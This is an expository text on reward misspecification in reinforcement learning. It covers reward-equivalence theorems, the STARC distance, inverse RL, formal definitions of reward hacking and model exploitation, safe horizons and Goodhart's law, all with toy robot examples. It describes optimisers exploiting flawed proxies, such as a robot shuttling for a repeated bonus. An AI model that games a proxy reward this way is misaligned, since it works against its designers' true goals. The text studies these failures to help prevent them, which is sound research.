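Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies alike in a fixed environment exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states. The theorem assumes finitely many actions, finitely many states, all of which the robot can reach, and policies that depend only on the current state.

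*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same constant $c > 0$. Giving a reward of 20 at the door and 19 by the toll road doubles every return.

*Potential shaping* gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R(s,a,s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s').$$

At each step, the robot's reward falls by the potential of the state it leaves and rises by the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over a whole history, these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting state. Entering $s_1$ at the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and leaving it at the next step subtracts $\Phi(s_1)$, which discounting turns into $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens at every later state, so every history that starts in $s_0$ loses $\Phi(s_0)$. A policy's expected return therefore falls by the average potential of the starting states, which is the same for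 all policies.

Designers use shaping to guide a program that would otherwise take a long time to reach its first reward. Suppose the depot has potential 2, the bridge 6 and the door 0. The reward for moving from the depot to the bridge is now 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the reward for moving from the bridge to the door is 10 − 6 = 4. Going back from the bridge to the depot gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2. The last column below shows a cruder method, a bonus of 4 for each arrival at the bridge.

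| Route | Original return | Shaped return | Return with bridge bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Bridge, door | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Bridge, depot, bridge, door | 7.29 | 5.29 | 14.53 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | −2 | 21.05 |

Shaping lowers every route's total by 2, so the ranking stays the same. The bonus reverses the whole ranking, and a robot trained on it does best by shuttling back and forth and never delivering anything. Giving the bonus only once would stop the shuttling, but it would still put the bridge (13) above the toll road (9.5). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that language models write for training other programs. These rewards need not be potential differences, so they are not guaranteed to keep the original ranking, and repeated bonuses can favour delay.

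*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that shaping preserves the ordering of policies even if the potential is a bad guide to how close a state is to the goal. The potential does have to be zero wherever an episode ends. Adding 1 to every reward shows why. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is shaping with a potential of −10 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. If rewards continue forever, every policy gains 10, so their order stays the same. But if the software stops counting at delivery, the toll road gains 1 and the bridge route gains 1.9, which puts the bridge route ahead, 10.9 to 10.5.

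In the same example, each step around a loop earns a shaping reward of 1, so the common explanation that loops earn no shaping reward is wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that looping is useless because the discounted total shaping reward is the same for every policy.

*Redistribution over next states* changes what the robot gets for each possible result of an action but keeps the average:

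$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. Suppose the robot can hand a parcel to a courier, who is equally likely to leave it in a locker or with a neighbour. One reward pays 2 for the locker and 0 for the neighbour, written (2, 0), and another pays (1, 1). Both average 1, so no policy's expected return depends on which one the programmer chose. Redistribution also allows any change at all to the reward for an impossible transition.

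### Why nothing else works

Scaling multiplies every policy's return by the same positive constant, shaping adds the same constant to every return, and redistribution leaves returns unchanged, so all three preserve the ranking. The harder half of the theorem is that no other change preserves it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this roughly as follows.

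1. Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ rank all policies alike. Expected return is linear in the visit counts, and any mixture of two policies' visit counts belongs to some policy. The uniqueness argument for utilities over lotteries therefore carries over, and $J_2 = \alpha J_1 + \beta$ for some $\alpha > 0$.
2. Scaling removes $\alpha$ and shaping removes $\beta$. What remains is a pair of rewards that give every policy exactly the same return, so the inner product of their difference with every policy's visit counts is zero.
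3. That is possible only because visit counts obey certain equations whatever the policy does. The environment's probabilities determine how the visits to an action divide among the next states, and redistribution relies on this. Departures from a state must also equal starts there plus discounted arrivals, and shaping relies on that. A count of dimensions shows that the visit counts obey no further equations, so there is no room for any other change.

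With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. Redistribution accounts for 360 of these dimensions and shaping for 10. Only the remaining 30 affect the ranking, and their overall scale makes no difference. If two rewards rank all policies alike from one distribution of starting states, they also do so from any other, as long as the robot can still reach every state.

### The same best policy but a different ranking

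Two reward functions can agree on the best policy and still be a hackable pair. Such agreement seems enough for many applications, since an optimiser is supposed to find the best policy and ignore the rest. But suppose there is a single choice among three actions, with rewards (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2). Both reward functions rank the first action highest, yet replacing the second action with the third lowers the return under (3, 2, 0) and raises it under (3, 0, 2).

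The disagreement is harmless only if the optimiser always succeeds. Suppose the designer wants (3, 2, 0), and training produces a policy that takes the highest-reward action 80% of the time and the second-highest 20% of the time. By the designer's standard, the policy earns 2.8 if trained on (3, 2, 0) and 2.4 if trained on (3, 0, 2). If the best action becomes unavailable and the policy always takes the second-highest instead, it earns 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend preserving the entire policy order because reinforcement learning often fails to find a global optimum.

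Two reward functions can also order the three actions the same way and still rank policies differently, because the ordering theorem covers random policies. Tossing a coin between the first and last actions has an expected reward of 1.5 under both (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), which is worse than the middle action under the first function and better under the second.

A much larger family of changes keeps only the best policies. One can choose any new number $\psi(s)$ to be the best return available from each state, and then any reward $R_2$ for which

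$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')] \leq \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. In the single choice, this means that the first action keeps the top score and the others can have any lower ones. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some pairs of rewards share all their optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently.

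Two rewards that rank all policies alike may still give different results in training. Shaping depends on this, since its purpose is to change what a program tries early on. The theorem covers which policies score higher, not whether a learning program will find them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming that shaping is harmless for every learning rule, or for programs that estimate values with nonlinear functions such as neural networks.

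### The same rewards in a different environment

The formula for redistribution contains the environment's probabilities, so two rewards can rank all policies alike in one environment but not in another. Suppose the robot with the courier could instead deliver the parcel itself, for a reward of 1.5. If the courier is equally likely to use the locker or the neighbour, (2, 0) and (1, 1) both make the courier worth 1, so the robot delivers the parcel itself. If the courier starts using the locker 90% of the time, the courier is worth 1.8 under (2, 0) and the robot hands the parcel over, but under (1, 1) the courier is still worth 1 and the robot still delivers the parcel itself.

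A smaller change in the odds can have the same effect if the rewards are larger. The reward (1 + x, 1 − x) averages 1 at equal odds for any x. If the chance of the locker rises to 51%, the average becomes 1 + 0.02x, which exceeds 1.5 when x is above 25. So near-identical environments are no guarantee by themselves.

Skalse and Abate illustrate how much two rewards can differ and still rank all policies alike, using a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. The other gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves left. Trying to go right averages 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and trying to go up or down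 averages 0, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. On a dry grid, where the robot always moves in the direction it tries to go, the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

Whether shaping preserves the ranking of policies similarly depends on the discount factor. Suppose the robot can go to the door directly or through a warehouse. Adding 99 to the reward for reaching the warehouse and subtracting 100 from the reward for the next step leaves the warehouse route's return unchanged when $\gamma = 0.99$, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. When $\gamma = 0.95$, the same change makes the route look better by 99 − 0.95 × 100 = 4. Multiplying both adjustments by 1,000 makes it look better by 4,000, enough to outweigh the original rewards.

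If the discount factor is fixed, rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping rank policies alike whatever the transition probabilities are. A few other pairs of rewards do too. For example, if a reward is positive for one action in one state and zero everywhere else, policies rank by how often they take that action, so changing how the reward depends on the next state makes no difference as long as it stays positive. Forbidding rewards to depend on the next state only partly solves this, because shaping terms must then be averaged over next states using one environment's transition probabilities, and the ranking may not be preserved if those probabilities change.

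### The STARC distance

A designer usually wants to know how far apart two rankings are. Comparing the rewards number by number does not measure this. A reward and a million times that reward are far apart numerically but rank all policies alike, while 0.001 times a reward and −0.001 times it are close together but rank the policies in opposite orders. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that every neighbourhood of a reward, however small, contains other rewards with an identical ranking, because adding a little shaping leaves the ranking unchanged.

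Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove these differences before they measure anything. STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison" and covers a family of distances. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a convenient member of it:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
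2. Divide it by its length (the square root of that sum), unless the length is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

When the robot repeatedly chooses among the same three actions in a single state, step 1 amounts to subtracting the average reward. The reward (3, 2, 0) becomes (4/3, 1/3, −5/3), and (3, 0, 2) becomes (4/3, −5/3, 1/3). Both results have length 2.16, and the distance between the two rewards is 0.65. The distance from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 1, 0) is 0.19, and the distance to (6, 4, 0) is 0. Each standardised reward is an arrow pointing towards the visit counts that earn the most reward, and the distance depends only on the angle between the arrows. For (3, 2, 0) and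 (3, 0, 2), that angle is about 82 degrees, even though the two rewards have the same best action.

Another version of step 1 replaces each action's reward with how much better that action is, on average, than following a fixed reference policy. Software can estimate this difference from samples without knowing the environment's probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits how much true return one can lose by optimising the wrong reward. They also prove that when the distance is large, some change of policy that looks acceptable under the wrong reward substantially lowers the true return. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. In an experiment on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward.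 EPIC, an earlier measure that removes shaping but not redistribution, had a correlation of 0.78.

Estimates from samples are less reliable than the exact distance. The same researchers estimated distances, on a scale from 0 to 2, for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. They got 0.90 between the intended reward and a shaped copy of it, though the true distance is 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward. Because noise seems to raise all the estimates, they still put the candidate rewards in the expected order, but a single estimate is weak evidence of whether two rewards are equivalent.

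### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward they are pursuing. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the program can at best narrow the reward down to a class. The ordering theorem helps to show when that class is small enough.

A perfect optimiser always chooses the first of the three actions, whether the reward is (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2). Watching it is enough to copy its behaviour but not to learn how the other two actions rank. Someone who makes mistakes reveals more. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, has the person choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the best return that can follow the action and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, a person with the reward (3, 2, 0) chooses the three actions about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%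 of the time. With (3, 0, 2), the last two percentages are swapped.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited observations, such choices determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The inferred reward then ranks all policies in that environment as the true one does, so the STARC distance between the two is 0. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot operates in the environment where the person was observed and uses the same discount factor.

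Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, then for every reward that fits the observations there is another that fits them equally well but lies at, or arbitrarily near, the maximum distance of 1 from it in the new environment. The same holds if the discount factor changes, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. A robot that learned its reward in a simulator could therefore, in the worst case, have learned one that is the reverse of what its teacher wanted when the robot is used on the street.

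The guarantee also depends on correctly modelling how people make mistakes. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ when the truth is 2 infers rewards twice as large, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong value of $\beta$ is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is sure to preserve the ranking. Real people are not Boltzmann-rational, and Skalse and Abate find that even very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

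These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a learning program does not pick at random from the rewards that fit. Large adjustments that cancel in one environment, like the 99 and −100 for the warehouse, make a reward look contrived. If the true reward is simple, for instance because it rewards only one transition, and the program considers only rewards of that kind, shaping one candidate can no longer produce another. But this depends on an assumption about what the person wants, and watching them in one environment cannot confirm that assumption, however long it goes on.

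## Can an imperfect proxy be safe to optimise?

A designer who cannot write down the *true reward*, the function that captures what they want, has to use a *proxy*, which the system optimises instead. A proxy might be safe even if it doesn't rank all policies as the true reward does. It could give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward, as long as it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Raising the proxy return would then never lower the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates when such proxies exist.

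### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may tie two policies that the true reward separates, or separate two that the true reward ties.

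Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two rewards may be *equivalent*, ranking the policies in the set in the same order, or one may be *trivial*, giving all of those policies the same return. A reward that is always zero, for example, never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but it also gives a system nothing to optimise.

A *simplification* of the true reward meets a stricter standard. It ranks as equal at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it keeps all existing ties and never reverses the order of two policies.

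The definition covers every pair of policies in the set, not just the best policy, and Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes.

The main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rooms' values are listed below in that order, and the return is the sum of the values of the rooms the robot cleans.

| Rooms cleaned | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1.5, 3) |
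|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1, 1). The proxy (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the kitchen, is unhackable. If one plan scores higher than another on this proxy, it cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom, so the other plan can at most match its true return by cleaning the kitchen. The proxy (1, 0, 0), which also leaves out the bedroom, is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true returns are 1 and 2.

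A proxy can also ignore differences in how much each room matters. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable against true values of (1, 1.5, 2), because cleaning more rooms is always better under both. It is hackable against (1, 1.5, 3), because the kitchen alone (3) is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5). The proxy is the same in both cases, so a designer who doesn't know the true values can't tell whether it is safe.

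### Random policies

Both unhackable pairs become hackable if the robot can choose at random. With true values of (1, 1, 1) and proxy values of (1, 1, 0), cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleaning nothing else, has an expected return of 0.5 under both, so it ranks above cleaning the kitchen under the proxy but below it under the true reward. Similarly, with true values of (1, 1.5, 2) and proxy values of (1, 1, 1), always cleaning the attic returns 1 under both, while cleaning the kitchen 90% of the time has an expected true return of 1.8 and an expected proxy return of 0.9. The same kind of reversal makes two robots with ordinally equivalent scores take different roads.

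The main theorem shows that these cases are typical. A set of policies is *open* if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. For example, the policies that give every action some chance in every state form an open set. The theorem states that, on any policy set containing an open set, an unhackable pair must be equivalent or have a trivial member. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.)

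The proof is shortest for a robot that can toss a weighted coin once, at the start, and then follow one of two policies throughout. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both. It is the policy with the highest return under the second reward among those that are best under the first. Any policy with a higher second return would have a lower first return, which would make the pair hackable. By the same argument, some policy is worst under both.

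Under the first reward, any other policy ties with a mixture that follows the best policy with probability $\alpha$ and the worst policy otherwise. Under the second reward, it ties with a mixture that uses probability $\beta$ instead. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a mixture with a probability halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this probability.

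A robot whose choices depend only on its current state can't remember the coin toss. In a corridor, it can decide at random at every step whether to go left or right, but it can't pick a direction at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a geometric argument, which treats each policy's visit counts as a point in space. With 10 states and 4 actions the points fill a region of 30 dimensions, one for each action probability that is free to vary. Within an open set, the visit counts also determine the policy, since dividing an action's count by the total for its state gives the probability of taking it there. An open set of policies therefore becomes an open set of points. The argument then runs as follows:

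1. Choose a policy in the open set and call its point $f$. Every point close enough to $f$ belongs to some policy in the set.
2. Expected return is linear in the visit counts. The points with the same return as $f$ under the first reward therefore form a flat surface through $f$, like a contour line on an even slope. The second reward has a flat surface through $f$ too. (A trivial reward has none, because every point has the same return.)
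3. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the neighbourhood of $f$ into four wedges. In one wedge the first return is higher than at $f$ and the second is lower. Any policy in that wedge, compared with the policy at $f$, makes the pair hackable.
4. For an unhackable pair, the surfaces must therefore coincide. The two returns must also rise in the same direction, since otherwise every step that raised one would lower the other.
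5. One return is then a positive constant times the other, plus a constant. Because both are linear, this holds for every policy in the set and not only near $f$, so the two rewards rank all of them alike.

### Looking only at good policies

The theorem still applies if we ignore reversals among bad policies, which a competent learning program won't end up with. This is because the policies whose proxy return is within some fixed distance of the best also contain an open set, however small that distance is.

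Suppose a policy chooses once among three actions, with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and true rewards of 3, 1 and 0. One nearly optimal policy takes these actions 98%, 1% and 1% of the time. Changing the probabilities to 97%, 3% and 0% raises the proxy return from 2.96 to 2.97 but lowers the true return from 2.95 to 2.94. For policies even closer to the optimum, smaller changes of the same kind still raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

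Considering only nearly deterministic policies, for example those that take one action in each state at least 99% of the time, fails for the same reason. Considering only policies that are exactly optimal under the proxy does remove every reversal, but only because the proxy ranks them all equally and so becomes trivial. These policies may still be terrible under the true reward.

### Finite sets of policies

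If the cleaning robot never chooses at random, it has only eight policies, with gaps between their returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite sets of policies like this one, a true reward generally has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. Since a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, the result covers any deterministic robot in such an environment.

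We can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward towards its own negative and stopping at the first change in the ranking of policies. Going all the way would reverse every strict comparison between two policies, but each comparison has to become a tie before it reverses. At the first change, no strict comparison has reversed, so the new reward is unhackable, but it no longer ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. With infinitely many policies this method can fail, because some pairs may reverse as soon as the change begins.

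The path from the true reward to its negative must also avoid rewards that tie all the policies. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that this is possible only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original theorem. Suppose the cleaning robot can always clean the attic, always clean the bedroom, or toss a coin between them. The coin toss always has a return halfway between the other two, so if those two tie, all three do. A reward can only rank these policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order, or tie them all. Any set of only two policies has the same problem. The correction doesn't affect the theorem about open sets.

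Simplifications are harder to find than unhackable proxies because they must keep every tie. The true values (1, 1, 1) tie the three single rooms, so any simplification that still adds up room values must value all three equally. That makes it equivalent to the true reward, the reverse of it, or trivial. The proxy (1, 1, 0) avoids hacking only by breaking some of those ties. By contrast, (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2), which has no ties to keep.

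Adding one tie may also force others. If a designer decides that cleaning the attic doesn't matter when the other two rooms are clean, the attic's value has to be zero. The robot then has no reason to clean it even when the other rooms are dirty.

Some infinite sets of policies contain no open set, and on these a proxy can be either hackable or unhackable. Suppose three actions have true rewards (3, 1, 0) and proxy rewards (3, 0, 0). If the robot may take the first action or any random mixture of the other two, the proxy is a simplification: it ranks the first action highest and ties all the mixtures. If the robot may also mix the first and third actions, it can take the first action 20% of the time and earn 0.6 under both rewards. Switching from the second action to this mixture raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.6 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.6, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

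### When the model of the environment is wrong

A system can also rank policies wrongly even when its reward is exactly right. Many programs plan or train inside a *world model*, a learned prediction of what each action will lead to. Under the discounted "1 if delivered" reward, the delivery robot's return is 0.84 on the back road and 0.77 on the motorway. If the world model puts the motorway's chance of delivering at 99% instead of the true 90%, the motorway's predicted return rises to 0.85 and the robot takes the motorway.

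According to *RENEW* (2026), a policy trained in a learned model can find transitions that the model misestimates and earn high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) names it as the failure mode when robots use such models to rehearse or improve their behaviour.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitability by analogy with hacking. Two transition models are *exploitable*, for a given reward and set of policies, if some policy $\pi$ in the set has a higher expected return than another, $\pi'$, under one model and a lower one under the other. The coin-toss proof still works because the return of a mixture is the average of two returns. The geometric proof doesn't, because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, since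 changing a probability at one step affects everything that follows.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues replace the flat surfaces with gradients. In a finite environment, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The gradient at each policy gives the change in those probabilities that raises the return fastest. If the gradients under the two models point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the models are exploitable. If they point the same way throughout an open set, they do so everywhere, because the values of such functions on a small region determine their values elsewhere. The two models then rank all policies alike.

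It follows that every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models is exploitable on any policy set containing an open set. The proof works for any two return functions of this kind, whether they differ in their rewards or in their transitions, so the 2022 theorem is a special case. As with rewards, the pairs remain exploitable even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

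Every case of exploitation corresponds to a case of hacking. Suppose the true environment ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ and a faulty model ranks them the other way round. Keep the true environment and define a new reward

$$R' = \rho_{\pi'} - \rho_\pi,$$

the difference between the two policies' true visit counts. The return of $\pi'$ under $R'$ exceeds that of $\pi$ by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive. So $R'$ reverses the two policies just as the faulty model did, and it forms a hackable pair with the original reward.

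Some errors in the reward have effects that no error about the environment could have. Suppose one reward gives 1 whenever the robot sounds its horn and another gives 1 whenever it stays silent. The two rewards rank "always sound the horn" and "never sound the horn" in opposite orders. No error about the environment could reverse the ranking this way, because the return under either reward depends only on what the robot does.

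Finite policy sets also lose their general guarantee. In a counterexample from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a system sees one of two states, say a red light or a green one, and starts at either with equal probability. It earns 1 for stopping at red or driving at green. The three available policies are to obey the lights, to do the opposite, and to always stop. However the lights change, obeying earns the most, doing the opposite earns nothing, and always stopping falls in between. All transition models therefore rank the policies the same way, which makes them equivalent, so no pair of them can be unexploitable in an interesting way.

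This example is harmless, since a wrong model here can't mislead anyone. It shows that the existence theorem for rewards has no direct counterpart for models, but it doesn't show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite sets. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee a useful unexploitable pair.

### A safe horizon

They get a positive result by ignoring small reversals. Two transition models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$ under both models. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's predictions for any single action, measured as the total probability it assigns to the wrong next states.

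Earlier work on the *simulation lemma* bounds how far a policy's predicted return can be from its true one. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves the best possible version, after showing that the original bound says nothing at discount factors that researchers often use. When the reward is right, the error is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

If a model reverses two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each way, its errors about the two must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. That is impossible when $B \leq \varepsilon$. The largest $h$ that meets this condition is what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the safe horizon. Written $H$, it works out as

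$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \varepsilon + \sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon\,\tfrac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\,\right).$$

With any effective horizon up to $H$, no reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ both ways. If a designer will tolerate reversals worth up to 1, the most that a single step can earn, a model with an error of 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. A safe horizon of 101 steps requires a model a hundred times more accurate. A simpler rule, that the horizon should be below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives 10 and 100 steps for the same two models.

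The bound is tight, as the following worst case shows. A robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down. It can take a safe road, which never causes a breakdown, or a road that causes one with probability 1% at each step, but the model swaps these probabilities. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted return is 100 on the safe road and about 50 on the other. The model's breakdown probabilities are off by only one percentage point per step, yet choosing the road it ranks higher loses about half of the largest possible return.

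Typical errors may do less harm than the bounds allow. In two small examples with $\gamma = 0.9$ and very inaccurate models, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated control task. It suggests that the differences are probably small because the program looks only a few steps ahead, and that replanning at every step may also help. One task is little evidence, but the explanation fits the theorem.

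### Is the definition too strict?

The original definition of hackability counts any reversal, no matter how small it is or how unlikely a system is to reach it. If the true rewards for three actions are (3, 2, 0), the proxy (3, 2.001, 0) is hackable, even though a policy change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by at most 0.001. The definition doesn't distinguish this proxy from (−3, −2, 0), which is also hackable but ranks everything backwards.

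Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the standard "clearly too restrictive" and propose one that compares the optimised policy with a reference policy. They say the theorem requires a proxy to be a multiple of the true reward. This omits shaping and redistribution, which also give equivalent rewards, but their objection still holds because a designer is hardly more likely to find an equivalent reward than a multiple.

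Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply the same definition to a set containing only a reference policy and the best policy under a proxy they corrected using people's preferences. They prove that the corrected proxy is unhackable on this set under idealised conditions, such as error-free preferences. This guarantees only that the best policy under the corrected proxy does no worse than the reference policy.

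Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". They say the main problem is its symmetry. A complicated policy with a low proxy return and a high true return makes a pair hackable, but training is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change in the process. Simple policies of this sort are more worrying, because training may find them early, while both returns are still rising, and people may come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only reversals above some size, or weighting each by the chance that training will reach it. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice.

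For these reasons the theorem can't show that a particular proxy is dangerous. It does show that if policies can vary continuously, any proxy that distinguishes between them at all either ranks them correctly or ranks some of them backwards. Making a reward narrower or coarser doesn't change this. Skalse and colleagues apply the result to rewards for narrow tasks. If cleaning is only part of what a person values, a reward for cleaning is hackable with respect to everything they value. They say that a reward learned from data is almost certainly hackable too, and recommend using it to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before deployment. Any assurance that an imperfect proxy is safe has to come from limits on the available policies, on how far the system optimises, or on the size of the ranking reversals.

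## How much is lost by optimising the wrong objective, and what limits the loss?

If policies can vary continuously, almost any useful proxy ranks some pairs of them in the wrong order, but the resulting loss can be tiny or enormous. *Regret* measures this loss as the gap between a policy's true return and the best return available.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual warning about proxies. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How much a designer loses depends on what the proxy gets wrong and how hard the system optimises it.

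### Independent errors

Suppose a firm scores delivery plans with a proxy $M = G + X$, where $G$ is a plan's true quality and $X$ is an error independent of $G$. If $G$ and $X$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance, a plan that scores $m$ has an expected true quality of $m/2$. This is because, given the score, $G$ and $X$ have the same expected value by symmetry, and the two values add up to $m$. If the variances differ, the expected true quality is $m \cdot \mathrm{Var}(G) / (\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(X))$. For example, it is $m/5$ if the error has four times the variance of true quality.

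Suppose both standard deviations are 1. If the firm picks the plan with the highest proxy score out of 1,000, that score averages 4.58 and the plan's true quality averages 2.29. Picking by true quality would give an average of 3.24, so the average regret is 0.95. With a million plans, the chosen plan's average true quality rises to 3.44 and the average regret to 1.42. Using this proxy to choose from more plans therefore gives the firm a better plan on average, but one further below the best available.

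### Heavy-tailed errors

The result is different if errors are usually small but occasionally huge. Suppose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds $x$ with probability $(0.1/x)^3$ for every $x$ above 0.1. The proxy still has a correlation of 0.96 with true quality. To score at least $m$, a plan of quality $g$ needs an error of at least $m - g$. Averaging over $g$ gives a mean quality of $m/(2m-1)$ among plans that score at least $m$, as long as $m$ is at least 1.1.

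| Plans kept | Lowest proxy score kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Top 5% | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 1.2 million | 11 | 0.52 |

A plan can score 11 only if its error is enormous, and an error that large is hardly more likely for a plan of quality 1 than for a plan of quality 0. The highest scores are therefore almost no evidence of quality.

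El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of the proxy is useless, from a *strong* one, under which it is harmful. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring plans shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With a bounded goal and power-law errors like those in the table, the correlation becomes negative. Worse plans need larger errors to reach the top scores, and a power-law error that has to exceed some amount exceeds it on average by a margin proportional to that amount. The worst of the top-scoring plans therefore tend to have the highest scores.

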